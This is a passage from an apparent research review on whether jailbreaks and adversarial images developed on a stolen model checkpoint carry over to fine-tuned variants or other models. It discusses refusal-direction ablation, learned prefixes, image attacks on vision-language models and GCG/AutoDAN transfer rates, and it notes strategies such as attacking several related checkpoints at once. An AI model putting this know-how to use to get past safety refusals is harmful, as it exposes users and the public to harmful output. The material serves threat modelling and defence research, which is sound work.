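Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, also cite Zhao and others (2025), who found that models can encode harmfulness and refusal separately. In their experiments, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem replaced the activations of fine-tuned models one layer at a time. In nearly all the models, the first layer had some influence on refusal, but the largest effects came from late layers. They suggest that early layers detect harmful content using representations from pretraining, while later layers produce the refusal. This evidence is indirect, since an early layer's influence could come from many properties of the input.

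Judging from these results, pretraining probably gives the model a usable representation of harmfulness and, in newer models, some tendency to refuse. Chat training then builds or strengthens the connection between the two. The crosscoder results for Gemma 2 2B fit this account, because several refusal latents belonged almost entirely to the chat model. None of the studies tracked the connection as it formed during training, so the account remains an inference.

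### Refusals for lack of knowledge

Models also decline questions they cannot answer, such as a question about an invented person. Comparing these refusals with safety refusals is another way to find out how much of the safety direction concerns harm. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contains one prompt the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one it should refuse for safety, and a nearly identical counterpart to each that it should answer. The matching removes many of the differences in topic and style that affect comparisons between unrelated datasets.

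For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the average activation on answerable prompts from the average on refused ones. In six models, the two resulting directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also report that the projection of each direction onto a common line was between 0.92 and 0.95. This adds no new evidence, because the common line is halfway between the two directions and the projections therefore follow from the cosine similarity.

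The overlap was asymmetrical. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80 to 86 per cent accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, when guessing would give 50. Differences between the two kinds of refusal became clearer in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

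This finding seems to conflict with the claim that the standard direction mainly reflects harmfulness. The choice of layer may explain part of the conflict, because Son and colleagues report the layer with the strongest agreement. The prompts may also contribute, since a request for an invented person's phone number could look like an invasion of privacy as well as an unanswerable question. But the shared component is large enough to suggest that safety refusals also use some mechanism that is not specific to harm.

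### More than one direction

If several directions contribute to refusal, removing one may leave enough of the others for the model to keep refusing. The supervised Llama model in the table may be an example, because ablating its own best direction reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 99 to 79 per cent.

Researchers sometimes describe such a group of directions as a cone, which contains every vector made by adding them together in non-negative amounts. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes a way to preserve safety during fine-tuning, using a refusal cone estimated from the starting checkpoint. It considers three ways later training could weaken refusal. The activations for harmful prompts could move away from an unchanged cone. The cone itself could move. Training could also squeeze the activations towards a few unstable directions or the edge of the cone, where a small further change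 can more easily push them out. To detect a change in the cone, researchers have to estimate a new one after training and compare the space it spans with the space the original spans.

If only the activations have moved, a thief can still use the old directions to describe how the served model refuses, although an attack may need to shift the model's activations by a different amount. If the cone itself has moved, an attack designed to avoid the old directions may not avoid the new ones.

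### Directions in sibling models

The supervised Llama model that Du and colleagues tested also provides evidence about siblings, meaning chat models trained separately from the same base. Its developers trained it from the base model on the public Tulu 3 dataset, while Meta trained Instruct through its own process. Du and colleagues nevertheless treat the supervised model as an intermediate stage between the base and Instruct versions.

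When Du and colleagues ablated the supervised model's direction in its sibling, Instruct, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98 to 36 per cent. Adding the direction made Instruct refuse 98 per cent of harmless requests. The base model's direction had much less effect, leaving refusals at 95 per cent for harmful requests when ablated and 8 per cent for harmless ones when added. Ablating the supervised model's direction also removed far more refusals in Instruct than in the supervised model itself. Two separately trained chat models can therefore share a direction that matters for refusal, even if one of them has other means of refusing.

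How closely siblings agree probably depends on how their developers trained them. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways:

- supervised training on example answers
- supervised training on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe
- ORPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers

In all three model families, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. Ordinary supervised training and ORPO gave the most similar directions. In Gemma's late layers, their cosine similarity declined from 0.8 to 0.72.

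The ORPO data was prepared differently, with 11,179 pairs of answers instead of the 20,000 prompts used by the other methods, so the method is not the only difference. Still, a developer who went back to the base model and added safety reasoning to the training data might get a refusal direction quite unlike the one in a stolen chat model.

### Drift during ordinary fine-tuning

Developers often update a chat model to improve something unrelated to safety, but the update can still weaken its refusals. Arditi and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to weaken a model's safeguards. The later model may therefore be easier to attack than the earlier one.

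A lower refusal rate does not show how the refusal direction, r, has changed. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains Llama and Mistral models on several tasks in turn and tracks three quantities after each stage. The length of r measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests are on average. The cosine similarity between the new and original r measures how far the direction has turned. The fall in refusals after ablating r measures how much the model still depends on it.

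The direction and length of r can change independently. If fine-tuning shrinks r from (4, 0) to (1, 0), its direction stays the same, but harmful requests stand out only a quarter as much. If r instead becomes (0, 4), harmful requests stand out as much as before, but along a perpendicular direction. In either case, only ablation can show whether the model still uses r to refuse.

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifted in all three chat models it tested during supervised fine-tuning on instructions. Much of the drift occurred in the first pass through the data, and it continued more gradually after that. It was consistently strong in the layers nearest the output. The paper speculates that this drift may help explain why fine-tuning makes models less safe.

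Du and colleagues found the most effective refusal direction at layer 11 of 32 in all three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. If the direction stays stable there, large changes in later layers may have little effect on whether an old attack works. Some apparent drift may also be sampling error. In *There Is More to Refusal*, estimates from small samples differed slightly from the full estimate even though the model had not changed, so a cosine similarity of 0.96 after fine-tuning would be weak evidence of drift.

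These measurements are closer to the case of a stolen chat checkpoint than comparisons between base and chat models are. They suggest that a thief can't count on the refusal direction staying fixed through an update, even one unrelated to refusals. The drift also depends on the developer's goal, since some training methods are designed to hold the direction in place and others to change it.

### Old attacks on weakened refusals

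An attack can still work after the refusal direction changes if refusals have also become weaker. Suppose the stolen copy refuses when the component along its refusal direction exceeds 1.2. A plainly worded harmful request scores 4. The thief finds a disguise that lowers the score by 3, to 1, so the copy complies.

Fine-tuning then turns the direction until its cosine similarity with the old one is 0.6, but leaves the threshold at 1.2. If the disguise shifts the activations exactly as before, it lowers the component along the new direction by only 0.6 × 3, or 1.8. The result depends on how strongly the updated model responds to plain requests:

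| Score for a plain request | Score with the disguise | Response to the disguised request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | Refuses |
| 2.5 | 0.7 | Complies |

The refusal direction has turned by the same angle in both rows. In the second row, the old attack has lost 40 per cent of its effect on refusal, but it still works because there is less refusal to overcome.

This makes successful transfers harder to interpret. If fine-tuning had reduced the score for plain requests to 1, the model would comply without any disguise. Counting every harmful answer as a successful attack would then wrongly attribute to the disguise a weakness that anyone could exploit. Researchers therefore need to test the updated model on the same harmful requests without the disguise. If it answers 30 per cent of the plain requests and 35 per cent of the disguised ones, the stolen checkpoint has helped the thief very little.

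## Attacks on internal representations: a proof and its tests

Gupta and colleagues asked when a vector computed on one model, such as a refusal direction, would have the same effect in another. They argue that attacks on a model's input tend to carry over to other models, but attacks on its internal vectors carry over only if the two models' representations line up.

### Same function, different representation

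Take a model that turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x), and then into a single number, such as how strongly it leans towards a harmful answer. That number is the dot product of the internal vector with a fixed readout vector w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Now build another model by rotating the internal space. Let Q be a rotation and Qᵀ the rotation that undoes it. The new model's internal vector is Qᵀφ(x) and its readout vector is Qᵀw. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product, so

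(Qᵀw) · (Qᵀφ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two models give the same output for every input, so any input an attacker finds that raises the original model's output raises the rotated model's output by the same amount.

Adding a vector δ to the internal representation is another matter. The original model's output changes by w · δ, and the rotated model's output changes by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

The most effective δ of a given length points along w. For that δ, dividing the change in the rotated model by the change in the original gives the transfer ratio:

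R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine similarity between the two models' readout vectors. At 1 the attack keeps its full effect, at 0 it does nothing, and below 0 it pushes the output the wrong way.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Let the readout vector w be (1, 0), and let some input produce the vector (3, 1), so the output is 3. After a quarter turn, the same input produces (−1, 3) and the readout vector is (0, 1), so the output is still 3. Adding (2, 0) to the vector the input produces raises the original model's output to 5. In the rotated model, the same addition gives (1, 3), and the output stays at 3.

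If the rotation is random, R is zero on average, and its expected absolute value is about √(2/(πH)), which shrinks as the number of entries H grows. With 4,096 entries that is about 0.012, so the vector keeps about 1.2 per cent of its effect on average, and half the time that effect has the wrong sign. Gupta and colleagues also show that, with 4,096 entries, the chance that R's absolute value reaches 0.1 is below three in a billion.

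Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and no two separately trained models compute exactly the same function. The proof also assumes a single linear readout. It still helps in thinking about a model fine-tuned from a stolen checkpoint, because nothing forces R towards zero in that case. R would be 0.6 in the earlier example of a disguise that lost 40 per cent of its effect on refusal.

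### Tests on unrelated models

Gupta and colleagues began with image classifiers. Attacks that altered the picture lost little or no effectiveness when used on other classifiers. Attacks that altered the vectors at an inner layer worked on the attacked classifier but failed on others, even those with an identical architecture.

For language models, the internal attack was a learned prefix, also called a soft prompt. This is a series of vectors, 80 in these experiments, placed before the vectors for the words of a request. Training adjusts the prefix vectors directly, so they don't have to match any word in the vocabulary. Gupta's group used eight models with roughly 1 to 15 billion parameters and sorted them by vector length, because a prefix of 4,096-entry vectors doesn't fit a model that uses 5,120 entries.

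Prefixes that made one model comply with harmful requests almost never worked on another model in the same group. But the training was erratic, and success on the attacked model itself varied greatly from one random start to the next. Gupta and colleagues say this instability limits what they can conclude about language models.

### Thirteen variants of one model

The test most relevant to a stolen checkpoint used related models. Gupta's group fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters separately on Dolly and Alpaca, which teach a model to follow instructions, and on No Robots, which they describe as a safety dataset. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, up to 800, which gives twelve checkpoints across the three runs. The starting model is presumably the thirteenth model in the set.

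Learned prefixes now carried over consistently. Many succeeded as often on other variants as on the one they were learned on. This was true both between checkpoints of a single run and between runs on different data.

To measure similarity, Gupta and colleagues ran 100 passages of web text through the models:

| Pair | Average cosine similarity | CKA | Learned prefixes carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
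| Two of the thirteen variants | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | Yes |
| Two unrelated models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | Almost never |

Some unrelated pairs scored as high on CKA as the variants did, but only the variants had a high cosine similarity. The proof gives reason to expect this, since CKA ignores rotation, whereas a learned prefix stops working when the representations are rotated. The CKA scores are probably also too high. The rough formula given earlier for random data produces a score of about 0.98 for 100 inputs and 4,096 entries, even with no real similarity. The formula that Gupta and colleagues print also does not subtract the average activation, which would raise scores further if all the activations share a large common component.

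The variants are nearly identical and the unrelated models are nearly at right angles. With no pair in between, the experiment can't show how far the cosine can fall before prefixes stop working. Training was also short, at 800 steps. After chat training, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal direction had very little in common with the base model's, and months of updates to a commercial model might change more than these three small datasets did.

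The thief also can't use the prefixes, because a served model takes text and looks up the vector for each token itself, so customers can't insert their own. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) makes the same point about learned prefixes in general, and adds that replacing each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary doesn't solve the problem. The thirteen-variant experiment is therefore a test of geometry, and it shows that a short fine-tuning run can leave two models' internal spaces lined up well enough for a vector from one to work in the other.

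### Learned prefixes for harmless tasks

People who use learned prefixes for ordinary work face the same obstacle, because updating the underlying model can make their prefixes obsolete. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, managed to project prefixes from one language model into the space of another. *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (2022) tried something similar to avoid retraining prefixes after a model update. Its method needs the vectors that both models assign to words, which a developer has for its own models but a thief has only for the stolen one.

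A more recent test moved prompts between models without translating them. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained prompts of one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images, find objects in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs. On that model, the prompts beat methods that only change the prompt's wording by 1.7 to 3.4 points on a 100-point detection score. Loaded unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, they raised its score by 0.8 points. This gain is small, and the results come from single training runs that vary a good deal with the random seed. If the gain is real, the internal spaces of two generations in one model family are at least partly aligned.

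### Images as an attack that a customer can submit

Many served models accept pictures, which gives the thief an input that behaves more like a learned prefix. In a common design, a vision encoder divides the picture into patches and computes a vector for each one. A small network called a connector or projector then converts these into vectors that the language model can process alongside those for words. The converted vectors don't have to correspond to any word, and any customer can upload a picture.

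In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether attack images carry over among more than 40 open models. An image always worked on the model it was made for, across many harmful requests. It had little or no effect on other models, including those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Images made to work on eight models at once failed on every model outside the eight.

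They then looked for transfer where it ought to be easiest, among models that had started from identical parts. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful the responses were:

| Model that received the image | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model, after one pass through its training data | – | about 87.5% |
| The same model after three passes | about 30% | about 40% |
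| Models trained on the same data plus extra data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| A model trained in two stages | – | no transfer |

The three-pass model is a direct descendant of the attacked one. If the attacked model's score without the attack was also near 30 per cent, the image raised that score by about 57 points and the descendant's by about 10, so roughly a sixth of the effect carried over. Transfer was strongest after 1.25 and 1.5 passes and weaker after two, so the decline was gradual.

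The models with extra data share an origin with the attacked model but were trained in separate runs. The image raised their scores by 25 to 45 points, more than it raised the descendant's. Evidently, an attack doesn't always transfer better to a direct descendant than to a model that only shares an origin, although the baselines differ too much for a close comparison.

Attacking several closely related models together made the attack transfer much better. Images made on eight of them raised the ninth's score almost to the maximum, except when the ninth was the two-stage model, which resisted even these images. An attacker who steals several checkpoints from the same training run is therefore in a stronger position than one who steals a single checkpoint.

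### The connector was still changing

Learned prefixes kept working across Gupta's thirteen variants, but attack images lost most of their effect on descendant models within two more training passes through the same data.

The two-stage model's developers first trained its connector while holding the language model fixed, and then trained both together. In the one-stage model, both were trained together from the beginning. The two-stage model's connector was already different by the time its language model started to learn. Attack images from the one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage model. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how visual information enters the language model is critical for transfer.

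Their connectors also began with random weights. The researchers made their attack image after one training pass, when the connector was still quite new. Further training presumably kept changing how the connector converted images into vectors, so the same pixels would reach the language model as different vectors. Gupta's Llama variants, by contrast, started from a finished model, and the learned prefix entered the language model directly.

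*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* supports this account with two further results. Gupta's group ran 100 small photographs through pairs of image-reading models. Just after the connector, they judged no pair to have similar representations, although CKA was high for some. By the last layer, models built on the same language model represented the photographs in very similar ways. The group then attacked the connector's output vectors directly, without using a picture, and these attacks did carry over to other models. No customer could submit such an attack, but the result fits the idea that the connector blocks the transfer of ordinary attack images. The 2026 conference version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, states that text enters through a shared vocabulary of tokens, while pictures enter through a connector specific to each model.

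Schaeffer and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that images give the attacker too much freedom. A 20-token text attack has about 10 to the power of 100 possible forms, while a 512 by 512 pixel image has around 10 to the power of 2 million. With so many options, a search can easily find an image that exploits quirks of one model. This would also explain why attacking eight models at once took no longer than attacking one.

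If the attack fails because the connector changes, further training gives a developer some real protection. But if it fails because the images fit the attacked model too closely, an attacker who searches differently may still succeed. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier failures to this overfitting and reports much better transfer from images made under tighter constraints.

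### Which part of the model the developer retrains

*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest replication with fine-tuned relatives. They made attack images on two sizes of the open model Qwen2-VL and then fine-tuned it on 3,927 examples of careful reasoning about unsafe requests. Varying which parts they trained showed where the attacks failed to transfer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which ordinary attack images succeeded. The ranges cover four limits on how much the attack could alter the image.

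| Parts trained further | 2 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (the attacked model) | 80–95 | 85–99 |
| Language model | 27–52 | 41–71 |
| Language model and connector | 24–47 | 43–65 |
| Language model and vision encoder | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Training the connector made almost no difference here, which complicates the explanation from Schaeffer's experiments. Qwen2-VL's connector was already well trained, so a few thousand more examples may have changed it very little. Training the vision encoder stopped the attack completely. The broader version of the explanation still fits, because the encoder and connector together determine which vectors the language model receives.

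On a separate test that invites toxic continuations, the fully retrained larger model wrote something toxic less often with an ordinary attack image (8 to 11 per cent of the time) than with no attack (15 per cent). Wang and colleagues also show an example in which this model identifies such an image as malicious and refuses.

Keeping the image encoder and connector unchanged did not guarantee that an attack would still work. In another experiment, the researchers trained only the language model, this time on 205,000 examples of general question answering about pictures, and the attacks' success rate fell from 85–99 per cent to 4–35 per cent.

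However, the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model produced a particular opening phrase and did not refuse. If any answer other than a refusal counts, the images succeeded 76 to 91 per cent of the time on the fine-tuned model. But that model also failed to refuse 45 per cent of the harmful requests without any attack, compared with 0.4 per cent for the original, so Wang and colleagues attribute most of these successes to weakened refusals. The images may still have contributed, since they roughly doubled the rate. Testing the model with equally distorted but unoptimised images would help to settle this.

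Despite the zeros in the table, the fully retrained models were still vulnerable to some images, which the ordinary search had failed to find. Wang and colleagues also built an attack designed to account for later fine-tuning. With access only to the checkpoint the retrained models came from, it succeeded against them 96 per cent of the time at the smaller size and 87 per cent at the larger. However, its images carried over poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family.

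### Robots

In robotics, attack images have also carried over from a checkpoint to its fine-tuned variants. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) made image patches using OpenVLA-7B, the robot controller mentioned earlier, and placed them in view of a fine-tuned variant. The variant completed 98.25 per cent of its simulated tasks without a patch and 5.75 per cent with one.

Spoiling a robot's task is easier than a jailbreak, because almost any wrong movement can do it, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a coherent answer to a particular request. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) examined one such attack and found that the patch made the vision encoder register robot-like features at its location. A fine-tuned controller still has to recognise its own robot, so an attack that exploits this ability could well survive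 training that would break an attack based on an incidental property of the weights.

### Models without a separate adapter

Some multimodal models attach a vision encoder and a connector to a finished language model, a design that *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) calls late fusion. Others use early fusion, in which a single transformer processes text and images together from the start. Gupta and colleagues say that most of the largest models use early fusion, but they did not test any.

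Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Chameleon, a family of early-fusion models from Meta that converts each picture into 1,024 tokens. With their best images, the attacked model gave harmful answers to 72.5 per cent of requests the images had not been made for, compared with 2.5 per cent without an attack. The images did not carry over to other models. The reason can't be a connector that each developer trains separately, because Chameleon has none. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models still represent images too differently for the attack images to carry over, but nobody has confirmed this by measuring the representations.

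One of Rando's comparisons shows how much the step that turns images into tokens matters, even when the language model's weights stay the same. The researchers made their images using a smooth approximation of this step. One set of images succeeded on 70 per cent of requests with the approximation in place, but never with the real step. The success rate of a second set, which used a closer approximation, fell only from 71.3 to 47.5 per cent.

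These experiments compare different models, or different routes into one model. They do not measure how quickly an attack image loses its effect as a developer continues to train an early-fusion checkpoint, which is probably the situation a theft from a leading company would create.

### Where the analogy between images and internal vectors breaks down

The proof covers only vectors that someone adds directly inside the model, so it does not strictly apply to attack images. An image is an input, and two models that compute the same function respond to it in the same way, even if they represent it differently inside. If an attack image works on one model and fails on another, the two compute different functions, at least for that image. Gupta and colleagues treat attack images as similar to internal attacks because an image succeeds by delivering particular vectors to the language model, and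 another model's connector delivers different ones. The analogy is plausible, and their experiments support it.

Whether text attacks carry over also depends partly on internal similarity. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell et al. (2026) made models more alike by training them on one another's harmless answers, and text jailbreaks then carried over more often.

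The difference between inputs and internal vectors also limits a defence that the proof seems to offer. Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility that randomly reordering a model's weights could block internal attacks, and the conference version of their work describes mismatched internal spaces as a natural defence. Reordering would stop someone who could insert vectors from the stolen copy into the reordered model, but the thief can't do that. Reordering doesn't change the model's answers, so every text or picture that worked as a jailbreak before would still work.

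## Text attacks moved from a checkpoint to its variants

Researchers first studied this kind of inheritance in image recognition, where developers had long built new classifiers by fine-tuning public ones. Tan and colleagues credit *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Yinghua Zhang and others, 2020) with showing that images altered to fool a pretrained model fool its fine-tuned versions more often than images altered to fool other models do. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) exploited the fact that fine-tuning leaves the early layers of a vision model nearly unchanged. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, found similar transfer for text, using language models adapted to classification. However, it is easier to make a model choose a wrong label, or a robot make a wrong movement, than to make a model give a harmful answer.

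### Eight checkpoints and forty variants

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test on chat models. They fine-tuned eight open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters separately on each of five public datasets. Two datasets contained general instructions, two contained programming tasks and one contained school mathematics problems. They then made jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests on each starting checkpoint and tried the same inputs on its five variants.

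Without an attack, the starting checkpoints and the variants answered almost none of the harmful requests, so the attacks can't have succeeded just because the variants had stopped refusing.

The table gives results for GCG, a widely used automated attack from 2023. Each figure is the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded. The last three columns are averages over the five variants. Vicuna, in the last column, is the version trained from Llama 2 7B.

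| Starting checkpoint | Made and used on the checkpoint | Made and used on the variant | Made on the checkpoint, used on the variant | Made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, used on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43 | 43.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 48 | 48.4 | 17.8 | 9.0 |
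| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 64 | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72 | 70.2 | 39.6 | 21.8 |

The first two columns of results are within six points of each other for every model. Fine-tuning hardly changed how easily someone with the weights could attack a model, but it changed which inputs worked. For Llama 2 7B, attacks succeeded 47.4 per cent of the time with direct access to the variant and 24.4 per cent when transferred from the checkpoint. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 34.8 and 12.4 per cent. Across all eight models, the transfer success rate was between about a third and just over half of the direct rate.

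That proportion was fairly stable. On two other collections of harmful requests, the success rates were sometimes very different, but transferred attacks still succeeded at roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the direct rate. The subject of the fine-tuning also made little difference. GCG inputs from Llama 2 7B worked on 21 to 27 per cent of requests across its five variants, and with only 100 requests per variant, chance alone could produce that spread.

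The type of attack mattered more. GCG produces strings that look like gibberish, while AutoDAN, another standard method, produces readable text. AutoDAN's inputs kept between 39 and 79 per cent of their direct success rate. A string that depends on one model's exact weights is probably easier to disrupt than persuasive writing.

### How much the right checkpoint helps

The last column of the table roughly shows how much better GCG inputs transferred from a variant's own starting checkpoint than from unrelated models. Inputs made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna together did worse than inputs from the variant's own checkpoint on six of the other seven models, often by a wide margin. On DeepSeek they did better, at 19.0 per cent against 17.2.

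The attacks rarely carried over to models that shared the Llama 2 name but not the weights. The inputs made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna worked on 40.2 per cent of requests for variants of Llama 2 7B, but on only 0.6 per cent for variants of Llama 2 13B, a larger model from the same release. Inputs made on Llama 2 7B alone worked on 24.4 per cent for the 7B variants. Vicuna is a relative of those variants, so the higher rate with Vicuna included fits the earlier finding for images that attacking several related models at once improves transfer.

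Standard attacks may understate the risk, because their designers mostly built them to work on the model under attack. Tan and colleagues tuned a method for transfer, and it reached average success rates of 63 to 89 per cent across the eight families. The rates were somewhat lower on variants that had also gone through RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

With this stronger method, having the right checkpoint was less of an advantage. Many inputs made on unrelated models also succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, although inputs from the variant's own checkpoint usually did better. Inputs made on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's variants than on Qwen's own. The harm from stealing a checkpoint depends on how much better its inputs work than those made on an open model, which anyone can already use. If an open model gives a 60 per cent success rate and the stolen checkpoint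 gives 75, the theft adds 15 percentage points.

The checkpoint helped much more when compared with attacks that used queries alone. On the Llama 2 7B variants, two existing methods that rely on trial requests to the target succeeded 0 to 5 per cent of the time. The tuned method succeeded 66 to 78 per cent of the time without querying the target, and 75 to 85 per cent with queries. Other query-based methods might have done better than those two, but a thief with both the checkpoint and an ordinary customer account is clearly in a stronger position than an attacker with only the account.

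### What the transfer score leaves out

An input counts towards the transfer score only if it succeeds on both the checkpoint and the variant. GCG succeeded on the Llama 2 7B checkpoint for 45 per cent of requests, so its transfer score there could not exceed about 45.

A thief would use only the inputs that worked on the stolen copy, so the relevant figure is the share of those that also work on the target model. If both experiments used the same GCG inputs, that share is 24.4 out of 45, or 54 per cent, for Llama 2 7B, and from 36 to 56 per cent for the other models. These rates are high for someone who can make several attempts.

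Some of the apparent failures may also be due to chance. A chat model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can succeed once and fail the next time. Angell et al. collected ten responses to each jailbreak, and for nearly one input in five, the scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum. Suppose every input works 70 per cent of the time on each of two identical models. If each is tried once per model, about 30 per cent of the inputs that work on the first will fail on the second and seem not to transfer. This would affect Tan and colleagues' results only if they sampled the responses at random.

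To check the automated judge, two people read 50 responses that it had counted as successes for the tuned method. They found specific harmful content in 37. The other 13 engaged with the request but were vague or incomplete, and none was gibberish. The check covered only one variant. It also included no responses that the judge had marked as failures, so it doesn't show how many real successes the judge missed.

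### Light fine-tuning

The fine-tuning in these experiments was brief. Each dataset had between 8,000 and 80,000 examples, and the models saw each example once, in batches of 16, for a total of 500 to 5,000 weight updates. A run on one of the smaller models took about 45 minutes on eight GPUs. A company that keeps training a leading model for months may change it far more.

The only evidence on heavier or different training concerns the tuned method. On the Llama 2 7B variant trained on general instructions, transfer stayed about the same when Tan and colleagues changed the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Adding RLHF lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points. But they used a general-purpose scoring model, and the training penalized moving too far from the starting model. RLHF designed specifically to strengthen refusals might have a larger effect.

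For models with 70 billion parameters, the success rate was between 52 and 64 per cent. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned these models only with LoRA and acknowledge that the result may not hold for full fine-tuning at that size. The best commercial models are probably larger.

The results apply best to a thief who has a released or nearly finished chat model that the developer then adapts to an unrelated task. They do not apply to a thief who has stolen a base model, because every starting checkpoint already had safety training. Attacks also carried over moderately well between variants of Llama 2 7B, so a thief who had one variant could use it to develop attacks on the others.

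### Predicting which inputs survive

Tan and colleagues trained the linear classifiers mentioned earlier, which predict transfer from the starting checkpoint's activations, on results from some of the variants. They then tested the classifiers on a held-out variant. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy levelled off at about 75 per cent or higher from around the fifteenth layer onwards, even when the held-out variant was the only one trained on mathematics.

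Whether an accuracy of 75 per cent is better than guessing depends on the mix of successes and failures in the test set. Only about a quarter of the GCG inputs carried over to the Llama 2 7B variants, so with that mix a classifier that always predicted failure would be right about three quarters of the time. In a related experiment, Tan and colleagues balanced the test set to contain equal numbers of successes and failures. If they did the same here, guessing would give 50 per cent and the classifiers had learned something useful.

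The classifiers may also have learned to recognise which attacks worked on the checkpoint rather than which ones transferred. An input that failed on the checkpoint counted as not transferring, so a classifier could do fairly well this way. The success of the tuned method, which uses these classifiers, is better evidence that the checkpoint's activations contain information about transfer.

### Twenty models compared

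Tan and colleagues compared models of known descent but did not measure how transfer varies with similarity. Angell et al. measured this in 20 open chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to a standard set of harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and scored every model's responses. They measured similarity using the nearest-neighbour overlap described earlier.

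The similarity between two models and the strength of a jailbreak on the first model both predicted whether the jailbreak would carry over to the second. In this sample, no highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so a developer could not treat a low similarity score as a sign of safety.

"Highly similar" has a limited meaning here, because scores above 0.5 were rare and a score of 0.5 means two models share about 67 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. A lightly fine-tuned variant would probably score well above that against its starting checkpoint. The sample includes successive releases such as Gemma 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B, but it was not designed to follow a single checkpoint through further training.

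This finding seems to conflict with the GCG results, in which about half or more of the successful inputs failed on Tan and colleagues' variants, even though those variants were presumably very similar to their checkpoints. Differences between the types of attack explain at least part of this. Most of the 33 kinds were ready-made templates, such as instructions to play a character or to answer in an unusual format, and were not fitted to a particular model. The GCG inputs were fitted to one checkpoint, so a small change in the weights could make them fail.

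A thief can write ready-made templates without a stolen checkpoint, but the checkpoint lets them test which templates work strongly without sending anything to the developer. The results suggest that the templates that work best on the checkpoint would be good ones to try on the served model.

Persona-style jailbreak templates transferred far more often than templates that hide the request in a cipher. Angell et al. suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while cipher attacks exploit quirks of individual models. One such quirk might be how well a model can decode a cipher that its safety training does not catch. A checkpoint and its descendant probably share more of these quirks than unrelated models do. Cipher attacks might therefore survive an update better than a move to another model family, but the study did not test this.

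### Making two models more alike

The correlation between similarity and transfer could have other causes, such as similar training data. To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell et al. changed the similarity of three pairs of models by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher).

The training data included the teacher's answers only to harmless instructions. Because fine-tuning can weaken refusals, the data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests. The similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair where Qwen2.5 14B learned from a larger Gemma 2 model, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

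After distillation, jailbreaks that worked strongly on the student succeeded more often on the teacher. This was true for all three pairs and at every threshold for what counted as a strong jailbreak. New inputs that an automated search fitted to the student also carried over better when they were made after distillation than before it.

The experiment shows that training on a model's harmless answers can make attacks carry over to that model. It is weaker evidence that similar activations are the cause, because distillation also makes the student's answers more like its teacher's. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, but the success of transferred attacks did not follow the same pattern. Angell et al. suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while an attack's success depends on the whole model. They tried only one training recipe, for one pass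 through the data.

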